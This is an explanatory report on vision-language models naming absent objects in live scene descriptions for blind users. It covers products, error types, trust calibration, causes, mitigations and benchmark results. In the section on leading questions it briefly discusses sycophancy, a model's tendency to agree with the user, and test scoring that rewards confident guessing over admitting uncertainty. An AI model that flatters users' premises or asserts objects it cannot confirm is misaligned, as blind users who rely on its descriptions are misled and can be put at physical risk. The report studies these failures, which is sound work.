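# Hallucinated objects in live AI scene descriptions and blind users' trust

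## What live scene description is, and what counts as a hallucinated object

In live scene description, an AI system says aloud what a running camera shows. A blind person points a phone at a room, or wears glasses with a camera in the frame, asks what is there, and hears an answer almost at once. The answer comes from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and replies in text or speech. For blind and low-vision (BLV) people, who have no sight or have partial sight that glasses do not correct, the tool can do some of what a sighted companion does. Be My Eyes (2026), a company whose app connects blind people with sighted volunteers, estimates that there are about 340 million BLV people worldwide.

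Vision-language models (VLMs) sometimes describe objects that are not there, an error researchers call object hallucination. For example, a description of an office may mention a nonexistent chair as confidently as it mentions a real desk. A sighted person could look and see that there is no chair. The effect on the trust of someone who cannot check by sight is less obvious. False objects might reduce that trust, or they might go unnoticed and leave it higher than the tool's accuracy justifies.

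### From volunteers to live video

The first remote describers were people. Blind users could send a photo to online crowd workers and wait for a description, or video-call a sighted person who talked them through the task (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025, *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*). Be My Eyes opened its volunteer calls to iPhone users in January 2015, according to the timeline in its *Making the world more accessible*, and by March 2026 it had more than a million blind and low-vision users and ten million volunteers. Aira sells the same kind of call with professional interpreters, and Chang and colleagues give the price as $65 a month. Aira quotes one customer who has the interpreters look for small things dropped on the floor. Human describers are limited because they must take in a moving scene and put it into words at the same time, and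 a volunteer may not be free when the user calls.

Apps that caption photos took over part of the job. Microsoft's *Seeing AI*, for example, is a free app that reads text, identifies products and describes pictures. Early captioning tools returned a description but couldn't answer questions about it. Be My AI, which Be My Eyes launched in March 2023 using OpenAI's models, added conversation. The user takes a picture, hears a description, and can then ask questions about it or add more pictures. According to Be My Eyes' help page *Using Be My AI*, the tool doesn't support video or wearable devices, but a user who doubts an answer can call a sighted volunteer from the same chat.

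With live video, users no longer have to take a photo to get a description. On 12 December 2024, OpenAI released Advanced Voice with Video, a ChatGPT mode in which the user talks with the model while the camera runs. At the time of the study by Chang and colleagues, it required a costly subscription and had a daily usage limit. They note that photo apps tend to give long, detailed descriptions, while the live mode gives short, conversational replies in a human-sounding voice. The live mode also works by turns, so the user mostly has to ask before hearing anything.

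Google's counterpart is Gemini Live. MacRumors (2025) reported in May 2025 that its camera feature, until then on Google's Pixel phones, was coming to the iPhone, and noted that it could be useful to blind people. The feature grew out of a research prototype. Google DeepMind's *Project Astra* describes a version of that prototype called Visual Interpreter, developed with Aira. It speaks as the camera view moves, without waiting for a question, and a human professional supervised early testers live while they used it. The general product initially developed differently. In August 2025, Google's *Gemini Live* announced a more "visually aware" assistant. One addition highlighted objects on the phone's screen, which is little help to someone who cannot see the screen.

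On 1 October 2026, Google launched Guided Vision, a mode of Gemini Live for blind and low-vision users. The user shares the camera, hears a description of what is around, asks follow-up questions, and gets spoken directions such as to pan right or step back when the view is poor (Keverenge, 2026, *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*). It runs on phones with Android 9 or newer wherever Gemini Live is available, and users can start it from TalkBack, Android's screen reader. Digital Matters' *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (2026), citing Google's launch post, reports that Aira's interpreters contributed tens of thousands of hours of data work and that more than 1,000 of Aira's testers tried the model. Google's intended uses include finding nearby objects and giving overviews of unfamiliar rooms. Replies are also getting faster. Google's newest voice model, Gemini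 4 Live, begins to speak after 0.39 seconds in the company's own tests (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Live With Faster Voice Responses and Live Translation*).

In May 2026, Apple also previewed an update to VoiceOver, the iPhone's screen reader, that lets users press a button, ask about whatever is in the camera view, and ask follow-up questions in their own words (Apple, 2026). The company promised the update for later that year.

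Glasses free the hands, which helps a person holding a cane or a guide dog's harness, but their descriptions are not always strictly live. Meta explains that when a wearer of its AI glasses asks about the surroundings, the glasses send a photo to the company's servers and play back a spoken answer, so the answer is based on a single frame. Wearers can also use the glasses to call a person. Meta's *How to call a volunteer using Be My Eyes on AI glasses* gives the voice command for reaching a volunteer, and Aira (2026) announced in April 2026 that its paid interpreters were also available through the glasses.

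All of these companies warn against dangerous uses. Apple tells people not to rely on VoiceOver's descriptions for navigation or where they could be harmed. Keverenge cautions readers against using Guided Vision to detect obstacles or replace a white cane, and Be My Eyes tells users not to scan medicine bottles with Be My AI. These warnings are hard to follow in practice, because someone who asks for an overview of an unfamiliar room is usually about to walk into it.

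### Hallucinated objects and other errors

The word "hallucination" came into computing from psychology, where it means an experience like perception that occurs without any external stimulus (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*). Object hallucination in the strict sense keeps that meaning, because the model names an absent object without having mistaken something else in the scene for it. Much of the research uses the word far more loosely, so an invented example helps to distinguish the errors.

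Suppose a blind visitor stands at the open door of a colleague's office and asks a live assistant what is inside. The room holds a desk with a closed laptop on it, a blue mug to the left of the laptop, and a paper shredder beside the desk. A card on the wall reads "Back at 3:30". A cardboard box lies on the floor just inside the door. The assistant describes a desk with a laptop and a red mug to its right, a waste bin beside the desk, an empty chair in front of it, and a card that reads "Back at 2:30".

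The chair is the object hallucination. A model learns that offices usually have chairs, which is partly why it might name one that isn't there. The waste bin is a misrecognition, a wrong name for an object that is present. The assistant gives the mug the wrong colour, an attribute error, and places it on the wrong side of the laptop, a spatial relation error. It also misreads the card and leaves out the box, and an omission can hurt someone just as a false statement can.

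Researchers classify these errors in different ways. Park, Kim and Kim (2025), in *HalLoc*, built a collection of about 156,000 texts, with each hallucinated word marked, for training software to detect such errors. They use four labels: object, attribute, relationship and scene (a wrong setting, such as "outdoors" for an indoor photo). Chen and colleagues use three levels, which do not match those labels.

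| Error in the office | In the room | In the description | Label in Park and colleagues | Label in Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object hallucination | No chair | An empty chair | Object | Object-level |
| Misrecognition | Shredder | Waste bin | Object | Object-level |
| Wrong attribute | Blue mug | Red mug | Attribute | Attribute-level |
| Wrong spatial relation | Mug left of laptop | Mug right of laptop | Relationship | Scene-level |
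| Misread text | "Back at 3:30" | "Back at 2:30" | None | None of its own |
| Omission | Box on the floor | Nothing | None | None |

Both schemes give misrecognition and object hallucination the same label, which is their most awkward merger for a blind user. The survey's example of an object-level hallucination is a model describing a picture of apples as peaches, where the fruit is real and only its name is wrong. *HalLoc* comes closer to the strict sense because its definition of object hallucination begins with "a non-existent object", but the next sentence refers to "the misidentified object", which is a different thing. Automatic scoring blurs the distinction further. CHAIR, an early measure that Park and colleagues review, compares the objects a caption mentions with a list of the objects in the image. If the list includes a shredder but no bin, a caption that calls the shredder a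 bin is counted as hallucinating an object, just like a caption that mentions a chair that isn't there.

Some errors are hard to classify even when the image is available. If a model describes a coat on a hook as a person by the door, it has misrecognized a real object, but the user may still greet a person who isn't there.

Omissions aren't counted because the method marks wrong words in a text, and when a description leaves out the box, there is no word to mark. *HalLoc* has no label for misread text, but MHaluBench, an older and much smaller test set, does.

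Published figures for "hallucination" are therefore difficult to compare. The assistant's one answer about the office contains one error if a researcher counts only objects that are not there, four under the *HalLoc* labels, five if misread text counts, and six if missing items count too. Of the 159,612 wrong answers in Park and colleagues' collection, 40,816 concern objects, about a quarter, and 75,627 concern attributes, so a detector could do well on the collection overall and still be mediocre at catching false objects. Those proportions reflect how the researchers built the set and don't measure how often models err in use.

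### Trust, reliance and calibration

The usual terms for how people deal with fallible machines come from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review *Trust in Automation*, which drew together research on pilots, plant operators and others who work with automatic systems. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. For a scene description, trust is the user's belief that the description is correct, and researchers usually measure it by asking users to rate their trust.

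Reliance is behaviour, and the visitor relies on the description by walking towards the chair to sit down. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, because workload, the effort of using the system and the person's confidence in managing alone also affect it. A user with no one to ask may act on a description they only half believe, while another may rate an app highly and still sweep the floor with a cane before every step. A study that collects only ratings therefore does not show what people would do.

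Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. If nine in ten of the objects an assistant names are present, a user who treats each one as about 90 per cent likely is well calibrated. Treating every object as certain is overtrust, and treating each as only 50 per cent likely is undertrust. Lee and See link overtrust to misuse (relying on a system where it fails) and too little trust to disuse (giving up a system that would have helped).

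In their review, resolution is how finely a person's trust follows differences in what the system can do. Suppose an assistant is right 98 per cent of the time about large printed labels and 72 per cent of the time about objects in cluttered rooms. A user who asks about each equally often and trusts every answer at 85 per cent is perfectly calibrated on average, but trusts the answers about labels too little and those about cluttered rooms too much.

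### Checking for a chair that is not there

A sighted user can check a named object with a glance. Each check lets them catch an error and refine their sense of how often the tool is wrong, which they need to calibrate their trust in it.

A blind user can check a description by reaching out or walking over, listening, asking again, trying a second app, or calling a sighted person, but each method has drawbacks. Asking again takes the least effort, but if the same model answers from much the same view, it may repeat its mistake. A sighted person's answer is far better evidence, though calling someone gives up some of the independence that made the app attractive. People with low vision can sometimes check by sight. One of the eight participants Chang and colleagues recruited was an 18-year-old with partial sight from Stargardt disease, an eye condition. He could hold up three chocolate bars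 but needed the model to tell him which had the most cocoa. Someone like him might notice that a chair the model described isn't there, but have no way to tell that it had misread a card.

Hallucinated objects are harder to check by touch than most other errors. If the assistant calls a shredder a waste bin, the user can discover the mistake by touching it. But reaching for a chair and feeling nothing doesn't show that the chair is absent. It may be half a metre further on, the user may have misjudged the direction, or the assistant may have misplaced a real chair. To establish that a room has no chair, the user has to search the room. Most people would stop well before that, and some would blame their own aim.

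Users never check many of the false objects. If the visitor only wanted to know whether the colleague was in, they will go on believing the chair is there. They have no reason to trust the assistant less next time, and they may repeat the description to someone else. The errors users discover are skewed towards things they tried to touch, sit on, pick up or talk to. Whether they end up trusting the assistant too much or too little therefore depends on how many errors they discover as well as how many the model makes.

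## Why vision-language models name objects that are not there

A VLM converts a picture into numbers and passes them to a language model, which builds a sentence one word at a time without first listing what is in the room. The model can add an empty chair to its description of the colleague's office because the numbers represent the room badly, or because chairs appear so often in sentences about offices. Researchers disagree about which cause matters more.

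### From camera frame to spoken sentence

An image encoder, a network that usually learned by matching pictures to captions, divides a still frame from the camera into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Another component converts these lists into visual tokens, which have the same format as the word fragments a language model works on. *UHP Detection* (Ezzati, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the typical design. The language model receives the visual tokens together with the user's question. According to *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the image comes in only at this point, and a model that learned from text generates everything afterwards.

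At each step t, the language model gives every word fragment in its vocabulary a probability,

p(yₜ | v, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where v is the image, x is the question and y₁ … yₜ₋₁ are the words so far. The model can take the most probable fragment every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). If "chair" has a probability of 0.3 after "an empty", sampling puts a chair there three times in ten. The chosen word then joins the words so far and influences the ones that follow. Speech software reads out the result, or the model produces the audio itself. Nothing in this basic process compares the finished sentence with the frame.

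*Watch Closely* (2025) identifies two stages where hallucinations can arise: the encoder may distort local details in the image, and the model may then favour words that usually follow the ones it has already written.

Testing such explanations often requires altering a model's parts or reading its internal activity, so researchers use models they can download. Much of the evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5, a small research model from 2023, and many of the experiments use POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether a photo contains a named object. We can only infer that the same causes operate in the same proportions in the much stronger models behind commercial live assistants.

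### Language priors and objects that go together

A language prior is what a model predicts will be in a scene before it takes the image into account. *Residual Decoding* (2026) calls it the most precisely defined and most studied cause of hallucination. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which LLaVA-1.5, describing a photo of a black cat on a green couch, added a dining table, a chair and some books that were not there. All three often appear with couches in the model's other descriptions.

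Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, asked whether the encoder or the language model caused the hallucinations. They took POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly and tested its encoder alone by measuring how well each picture matched the phrase "A photo of a [object]". The encoder was right 83 per cent of the time, so they attributed the errors to the language model.

The paper's other figures make this much weaker evidence about invented objects. A precision of 83.7 per cent and a recall of 98.3 per cent imply that the object was present in about 82 per cent of the sample. Most of the "hallucinations" were therefore real objects that LLaVA-1.5 had missed, and answering "present" every time would have scored almost as well as the encoder did. The same figures imply that the encoder rejected absent objects only about 15 per cent of the time.

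Ren and colleagues' second experiment is more persuasive. They compared the model's word probabilities with and without the image. The KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference, was 1.20 for right answers and 0.46 for wrong ones, so the image had less influence on the wrong answers. In one case, the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B gave the same answer, "seven", with a picture of Snow White and six dwarfs as it did with no picture.

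In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) searched for false associations. For each of 380 objects, a language model wrote 50 descriptions of scenes that might make a VLM report the object when it was absent. The researchers also generated pictures and adjusted them until the VLM answered "yes" while a separate object detector found nothing. They used these descriptions and pictures to retrieve real photos from a collection of billions, kept the photos in which the VLM wrongly reported the object, and checked whether similar photos caused the same error. Across three VLMs, they found more than 19,000 clusters of such photos, containing about 950,000 images.

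Some of the associations make sense. PaliGemma, one of the three models, reported cellos in photos of sheet music. Others are baffling, such as leopards in photos of beads. When people checked a sample of PaliGemma's images, they found the reported object in 5.2 per cent and couldn't decide about another 7.8 per cent. They also checked 137 objects that POPE had counted as PaliGemma hallucinations and found that 25.5 per cent were present, which is a reason for caution about the many results that rest on POPE.

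Such clusters are one reason why asking again can repeat a mistake.

Augustin and colleagues also compared models that differed in only one part. Three versions of LLaVA-NeXT had the same encoder but different language models. On one set of images in which PaliGemma had reported an object that was not there, the three versions reported that object in 49, 31 and 26 per cent of cases. Changing only the encoder also affected the average rate, which was 60 per cent with one encoder and 43 per cent with another. Using a language model ten times larger made almost no difference. Part of the variation comes from a general tendency to answer yes, since in both comparisons the versions that reported fewer false objects also recognized fewer real ones. Even so, one component alone is unlikely to explain the results.

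### Weak visual evidence

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Language Priors* that researchers have neglected the encoder, especially where answers are short. They changed the visual input to LLaVA-1.5 without changing its language model. Adding random noise to the image cut the model's accuracy on POPE from 84.2 per cent to 73.9 per cent, and shrinking the image to 112 by 112 pixels cut it to 75.1 per cent. Accuracy was 82.2 per cent with a weaker encoder and 86.4 per cent with a stronger one.

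This shows that poor visual evidence causes errors, but the overall accuracy figures on POPE don't separate missed objects from invented ones. It is reasonable to infer that a phone in a dim hallway would produce similar effects, but the team didn't test real darkness, motion blur or badly cropped views.

Xu and colleagues also mapped which parts of a picture influenced the answer. When the model reported an absent object, its attention was often on the wrong region, and in one example that region contained something that looked like the object. Some objects that seem invented may therefore be real objects misidentified, like the shredder described as a waste bin.

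The language model can also receive the right visual information and still answer wrongly. Bendre and colleagues trained a simple classifier on LLaVA-1.5's internal activity while the model answered POPE questions. From the eighth layer onwards, the classifier could detect whether the object asked about was in the image. By the twelfth layer, the wrong "yes" answers had formed.

### A coat rack in a dark hallway

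Bayes' rule shows how expectation and visual evidence work together. In terms of odds, the rule is:

odds after seeing the frame = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a model gives any hallway a 60 per cent chance of having a coat rack, and the hallway in front of the user has none. The initial odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. To update them, we multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting such a frame if there is a coat rack divided by its probability if there isn't. A dark frame gives only weak evidence against the rack, so let the ratio be 0.5. The odds fall to 0.75, which is a probability of 0.43. In a clear frame a rack would almost certainly be visible, so let the ratio be 0.02. The odds then fall from 1.5 to 0.03, which is a probability of about 0.03.

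| Frame | Odds before | Likelihood ratio | Odds after | Probability of a coat rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Clear | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The numbers are only illustrative, and a VLM doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly. But if the prior is accurate, 0.43 is the right probability to assign to a coat rack in the dark hallway. The assistant errs when it turns that probability into "There is a coat rack on the left." A model that sampled its answer from these probabilities would name the rack 43 per cent of the time. Greedy decoding would leave the rack out here, but would name it every time if the prior were above two thirds.

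A model can make the same mistake in good light if it gives the image too little weight. If it treats the clear frame's ratio of 0.02 as though it were 0.5, it arrives at 0.43 again. Turning on the lamp corrects the mistake when the cause is a dark hallway, but not when the model underweights the image.

*Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (Sanogo and Ardiccioni, 2025) reports a similar case with a real model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When shown a cluttered table without a fork, the model gave a probability of 0.85 that a fork was there. The probability fell to 0.42 after the model examined enlarged crops of the table, and to 0.12 after a second round. In terms of the coat rack example, the two rounds acted like likelihood ratios of about 0.13 and 0.19.

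### Long descriptions and leading questions

False objects tend to come late in a description. Chen, Yang and colleagues measured this in captions from six models in a Princeton study, *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026). When a false object and a real one are picked at random from LLaVA-1.5-13B's captions, the false one appears later in its caption about 83 per cent of the time. For the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, the figure is 74 per cent.

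One explanation is that the model infers new objects from those it has already mentioned, some of which may not be in the picture. Another is that models describe large, obvious things first and leave the small, difficult ones for later. To test this, the Princeton team asked models to begin with the least obvious things. Hallucinations then appeared much earlier in LLaVA-1.5-13B's captions, so caption length can't be the whole explanation.

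Models can invent objects in long descriptions that they correctly reject in short answers. In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, Han, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5 described a potted plant and a dining table that weren't there, then answered "No" when asked about each one separately. In a hand-checked sample of 100 short questions, the model was right 94 per cent of the time when it said an object was absent. Live assistants usually give short replies, as Chang and colleagues noted of ChatGPT, so this problem probably matters less for them, but a request for an overview of an unfamiliar room invites a longer answer.

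A user's question can also lead a model to name an absent object. "What does the sign say?" is a false-premise question if there is no sign, and the easiest way to begin an answer is "The sign says". Lu and colleagues' training method gives some evidence of how this might work. They withheld the image from a VLM and gave it an opening such as "There is a", followed by the name of an absent object. The model then described the object plausibly, but without such an opening it did not reliably invent anything. The researchers supplied the openings themselves, so this did not directly test the effect of users' questions.

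Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, is harder to separate from the other causes, and differences in set-up can evidently reverse it. Sanogo and Ardiccioni found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" to 68.2 per cent of POPE's hardest questions, which looks like a habit of agreeing because the object is present in only half of them. When Xu and colleagues tested the same model on the same part of POPE, it said "yes" only about 41 per cent of the time, judging by their precision and recall figures.

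The wording of the question also has a large effect. Augustin and colleagues asked PaliGemma about their misleading images in 11 ways. It wrongly answered "yes" 72 per cent of the time on average, but only 31 per cent when the question resembled one from its training. None of these results isolates sycophancy. To do that, a test would have to keep the image the same and change only what the user claims to believe.

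Training and testing can also reward guessing over abstention. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I can't tell". In the dark hallway, a model that answers "no coat rack" would score 0.57 points on average, while one that abstains would score nothing. If a wrong answer lost two points, the guess would average −0.29 points and abstaining would score better. POPE uses yes-or-no questions, and Augustin and colleagues told their models to answer only yes or no. These experiments therefore can't measure how often a model would have expressed uncertainty, and training a model to raise such scores would not teach it to do so.

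### What a live camera adds

With a single photo, the model's description and the user's question refer to the same moment. Live use adds timing problems, only some of which companies have documented. Meta's single-photo answers leave out anything beyond the frame, and Guided Vision's instructions to pan or step back show that Google expected poor views. Google's published response time measures only the wait before speech begins.

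The rest of this account is inference from how VLMs work. A model that samples frames from a video misses what the camera sees between them. Suppose it takes one frame a second and the camera covers 70 degrees. If a user sweeps the phone through 90 degrees a second, 20 degrees of the scene will appear in neither of two consecutive frames. The box on the office floor could be in that gap. The frames the model does receive may be blurred, which makes it rely more on its language prior.

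Delay can make a true description false. If an answer takes half a second to begin and four seconds to say, a user walking at one metre a second has moved four and a half metres by the end. A chair described as "in front of you" may now be behind them. The chair exists, so this isn't an object hallucination, though it may seem like one to the user.

Models can also hold only a limited amount of video in memory. LLaVA-1.5 turns each image into 576 visual tokens. At one frame a second, ten minutes of video would produce about 346,000 tokens, so designers of live systems have a strong reason to discard or compress older frames. If a system discards those frames but keeps the conversation, a chair it named by mistake could remain in the text after the images that would correct the error are gone. Testing would be needed to show whether any particular product fails this way.

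### Removing the causes to see what changes

If a proposed cause is right, removing it should reduce hallucinations. Contrastive decoding tries to remove the language prior while the model is writing. It runs the model twice, once normally and once with the visual evidence missing or damaged, and lowers the scores of words that the second run favours. Ren and colleagues leave the image out of the second run. In the simpler of their two versions, the adjusted score of each word is

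2 × score with the image − score without it.

In the coat rack example, this amounts to counting the visual evidence twice. The dark frame's odds become 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.375, and the probability of a coat rack falls from 0.43 to 0.27. The method also counts misleading evidence twice. It raised accuracy on POPE by up to 6.45 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 7B and 7.21 points for Qwen-VL 7B.

Other researchers doubt that such gains come from removing the prior. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) found that the improvements contrastive decoding brings on POPE are misleading. Bendre and colleagues then examined what happens inside the models under three methods. In the second run, one damages the image, another adds a misleading instruction, and the third discards the most useful visual tokens. A genuine remedy should push down false "yes" answers more than true ones. With the method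 that damages the image, the correction pushed a random false answer down further than a random true one 52.3 per cent of the time on LLaVA-1.5, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

In captions, most of the improvement came from excluding improbable words, a side effect of the methods that makes sampling behave more like greedy decoding. In the dark hallway, that change alone would stop a model from naming the coat rack 43 per cent of the time, without any better use of the image. Replacing the correction with random noise worked at least as well. Bendre and colleagues did not test the method by Ren and colleagues, but it uses the same kind of subtraction and should be checked in the same way. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) acknowledges that the second run doubles the computation, which is a serious drawback for a live assistant.

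Training experiments give stronger evidence about the causes. Lu and colleagues had a model describe pictures, then had it write false sentences, without seeing the pictures, about absent objects that usually accompany the ones mentioned. They replaced some of the original sentences with these and trained the model to prefer its original descriptions. Han and colleagues had a model generate several descriptions of each picture, asked it short questions about every object mentioned, and trained it to prefer the description with the fewest contradictions. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that contained a hallucination. Each team used a different benchmark.

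| Training method | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected hallucinations (Lu and colleagues) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.0 | 23.2 |
| Injected hallucinations | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 38.1 | 28.8 |
| Injected hallucinations | Qwen2-VL-7B | 44.4 | 23.8 |
| Self-consistency (Han and colleagues) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.4 | 10.3 |
| Self-consistency | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 49.5 | 32.4 |
| Self-consistency | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.6 | 25.2 |

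The 23.2 per cent in the first row came from a larger set of training pictures. Lu and colleagues used a smaller set, which gave 38.1 per cent, to test which parts of their method mattered. The figure rose to 44.4 per cent when they inserted random absent objects instead of ones that usually appear together, so about half the improvement depended on co-occurrence. Placing the false sentences late in the description mattered much less, since the figure was 39.7 per cent without it.

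The same training did not improve LLaVA-1.5's score on POPE's standard yes/no questions. Xu and colleagues found that training LLaVA-1.5 against false captions written by a language model raised its POPE accuracy only from 84.2 to 84.9 per cent, while training it on subtly altered images that had made it answer wrongly raised accuracy to 88.1 per cent. These results suggest that language priors matter more in long descriptions and visual errors more in short answers. Both probably affect live use, where people ask about single objects as well as for overviews.

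Self-consistency training barely helped Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the most recent model in the table. It also lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions about relations between objects from 73.9 to 64.5 per cent. LLaVA-NeXT's descriptions covered 59.7 per cent of the objects present, down from 63.1. A model can avoid some false statements by saying less, but it may then leave out an object that matters to a blind user, such as a box on the floor.

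Training PaliGemma on DASH's misleading images also helped, to a limited extent. Its accuracy on a hard test built from such images rose from 56.4 to 68.0 per cent, but its POPE score fell slightly, from 87.2 to 86.4.

Consistency can also be used to check an answer after the model gives it. Ezzati and colleagues altered the image in ten ways that kept its content, reworded the claim, and asked about its opposite. A model that accepts "There is a cat" should reject "There is no cat". Their detector used the pattern of answers to rank a random wrong answer from Qwen2.5-VL as more suspect than a random right one about 84 per cent of the time on one benchmark, but only 60 per cent of the time for InstructBLIP on a harder one. The full check needs 30 runs of the VLM and works only for yes/no questions.

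Simpler checks based on disagreement between answers miss errors that the model repeats consistently. An app could show users several answers to compare, but a repeated error would look like confirmation.

Some detectors use a model's internal signals instead, which takes little extra time. Chen and colleagues at Princeton found that two of them, which track the model's attention to the image or to its earlier words, relied heavily on a word's position in the description. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, these two worked almost as well when the researchers replaced the picture with a blank grey one. Their accuracy fell to near chance when the prompt asked for small objects first, an order the researchers note an assistive tool might need. Combining all seven detectors with word position rated a false object as more likely to be hallucinated than a real one 89 per cent of the time, against 83 per cent for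 position alone.

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) goes further by intervening in the signals. In five models, the researchers located components that contributed to false answers on POPE's hardest questions. Suppressing these components cut object hallucinations by up to 76 per cent and lowered accuracy by no more than two percentage points. This is good evidence that the components help cause the errors, at least in yes/no answers.

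Having a model re-examine a picture tests whether it gathered enough evidence the first time. The method that Sanogo and Ardiccioni used on the table without a fork finds uncertain claims, enlarges neglected parts of the image and asks the model again. On open-ended questions, it reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's hallucination rate from 38.5 to 28.7 per cent. It brought a 12.2-point improvement for attributes such as colour, but only 5.4 points for relations between objects. On POPE, re-examining claims at random helped much less. The method can also miss a false object if the model's attention doesn't indicate where to look. Each answer took about eight seconds on a powerful data-centre chip, compared with three for the ordinary model, and the researchers consider that too slow for real-time use.

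## How often it happens in benchmark tests

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of pictures or videos with tasks and reference answers. Recent benchmarks have produced very different results on object hallucination. In one, the newest models almost never named an absent object, while in another, leading models did little better than guessing when a question mentioned an absent object. Both results can be right, because the researchers showed the models different material, asked for different kinds of answer and counted different errors.

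### Counting false objects in a description

Anna Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR in 2018, in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. Captioning models at that time usually wrote one short sentence about each picture. CHAIR checks the objects in a caption against lists from COCO, a large collection of everyday photos in which people have labelled 80 kinds of object. It produces two rates:

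object rate = absent objects named ÷ all objects named

sentence rate = sentences that name an absent object ÷ all sentences

Suppose a living room contains a couch, a television and a dining table, and an assistant describes it this way: "A couch faces a television. A chair stands beside the dining table. There is a potted plant in the corner." The room has no chair or plant, so two of the five objects mentioned are false and the object rate is 40 per cent. Two of the three sentences contain a false object, so the sentence rate is 67 per cent. If the assistant had put both false objects in one of the three sentences, the sentence rate would be 33 per cent, although the user would hear about the same two false objects. Many later studies treat a whole description as one unit, which would give a rate of 100 per cent here.

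The length of a description also affects these figures. If the assistant had named ten more objects, all of them real, the object rate would have fallen from 40 to 13 per cent, even though the chair and the plant would still be in the description. The share of descriptions that contain a false object rises with length instead. If each object a model names has a 5 per cent chance of being false, independently of the others, about 10 per cent of its two-object descriptions will contain a false object, as will about 54 per cent of its 15-object descriptions. A study could correctly report 5, 10 or 54 per cent for this model. The figures for real models probably vary even more with length, since their false objects tend to come late in a description.

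CHAIR is limited for indoor use because it covers only 80 kinds of object, which include chairs, couches and potted plants but not doors, stairs or cardboard boxes. If an assistant invented a staircase at the end of a hallway, CHAIR would not count it as an error.

### Asking about one object at a time

In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), Yifan Li and colleagues tested models with yes-or-no questions instead of asking them for descriptions. Half of the questions in their test, POPE, are about objects in the picture and half are about absent ones. The researchers chose the absent objects in three ways, and the table shows how each might work for a photo of a desk with a laptop on it.

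| Version | How it selects an absent object | Possible question |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any object that is not in the picture | Is there a giraffe in the image? |
| Popular | One of the most common objects in the whole collection | Is there a person in the image? |
| Adversarial | An object that often appears with those in the picture | Is there a computer mouse in the image? |

The adversarial version is the most relevant to an office or a kitchen because its questions cover objects that a model's language prior would lead it to add. A model can answer correctly about unlikely objects, such as giraffes, and still report a computer mouse on desks that don't have one.

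Each version has 3,000 questions, 1,500 of them about absent objects, and most papers report only the overall accuracy. A model that wrongly reports 450 of the absent objects (30 per cent) as present and makes no other mistakes scores 85 per cent. A model that misses 450 real objects but never reports an absent one as present gets the same score.

Other published figures sometimes allow a better estimate. Sanogo and Ardiccioni (2025) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" to 68.2 per cent of the adversarial questions, which means it accepted at least 36 per cent of the absent objects. Xu and colleagues counted fewer "yes" answers for the same model, too few to imply such a minimum.

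CHAIR and POPE also correspond to different uses of a live assistant. CHAIR counts the absent objects a model mentions when describing a scene, as it would if a user asked "What's in this room?" POPE uses questions that already name an object, such as "Is there a chair?", so a model can hallucinate just by answering yes.

### Very few in one-sentence descriptions

The most reassuring recent result comes from *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026), which tested nine models released between 2017 and 2025. Four were older captioning systems, and the five newer models were GPT-4, an early Gemini model, OpenAI's o1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. The test images were 100 photos from COCO and 100 film stills. Ten research assistants chose the stills because understanding them required reasoning about people's behaviour, such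 as a boy yelping as a nurse gives him an injection.

For the newer models, the researchers used a definition of hallucination close to the strict one. When a model's description differed from those written by people, they asked the model about specific parts of the picture to find out whether it had invented an object or misnamed a real one. For example, when Gemini mentioned a second gun in one still, they found that it had mistaken a wall lamp for a gun and recorded a recognition error. The 2017 system mentioned a frisbee that matched nothing in the picture, so they recorded a hallucination.

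The older systems hallucinated significantly more often on the film stills than on the COCO photos. The newer models hallucinated very little on either set, and the early Gemini model didn't hallucinate at all. Part of the improvement may come from how hallucinations were counted, because the written definition for the older systems also covers wrongly classified objects. But the progress is real, because the newer models' descriptions were about as close to the best human description as other good human descriptions were.

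A test on 200 pictures can't rule out occasional false objects. Even if a model makes no such errors, its true error rate could be as high as about 1.5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. At that rate, someone who asked for 20 descriptions a day would hear roughly two descriptions with false objects each week.

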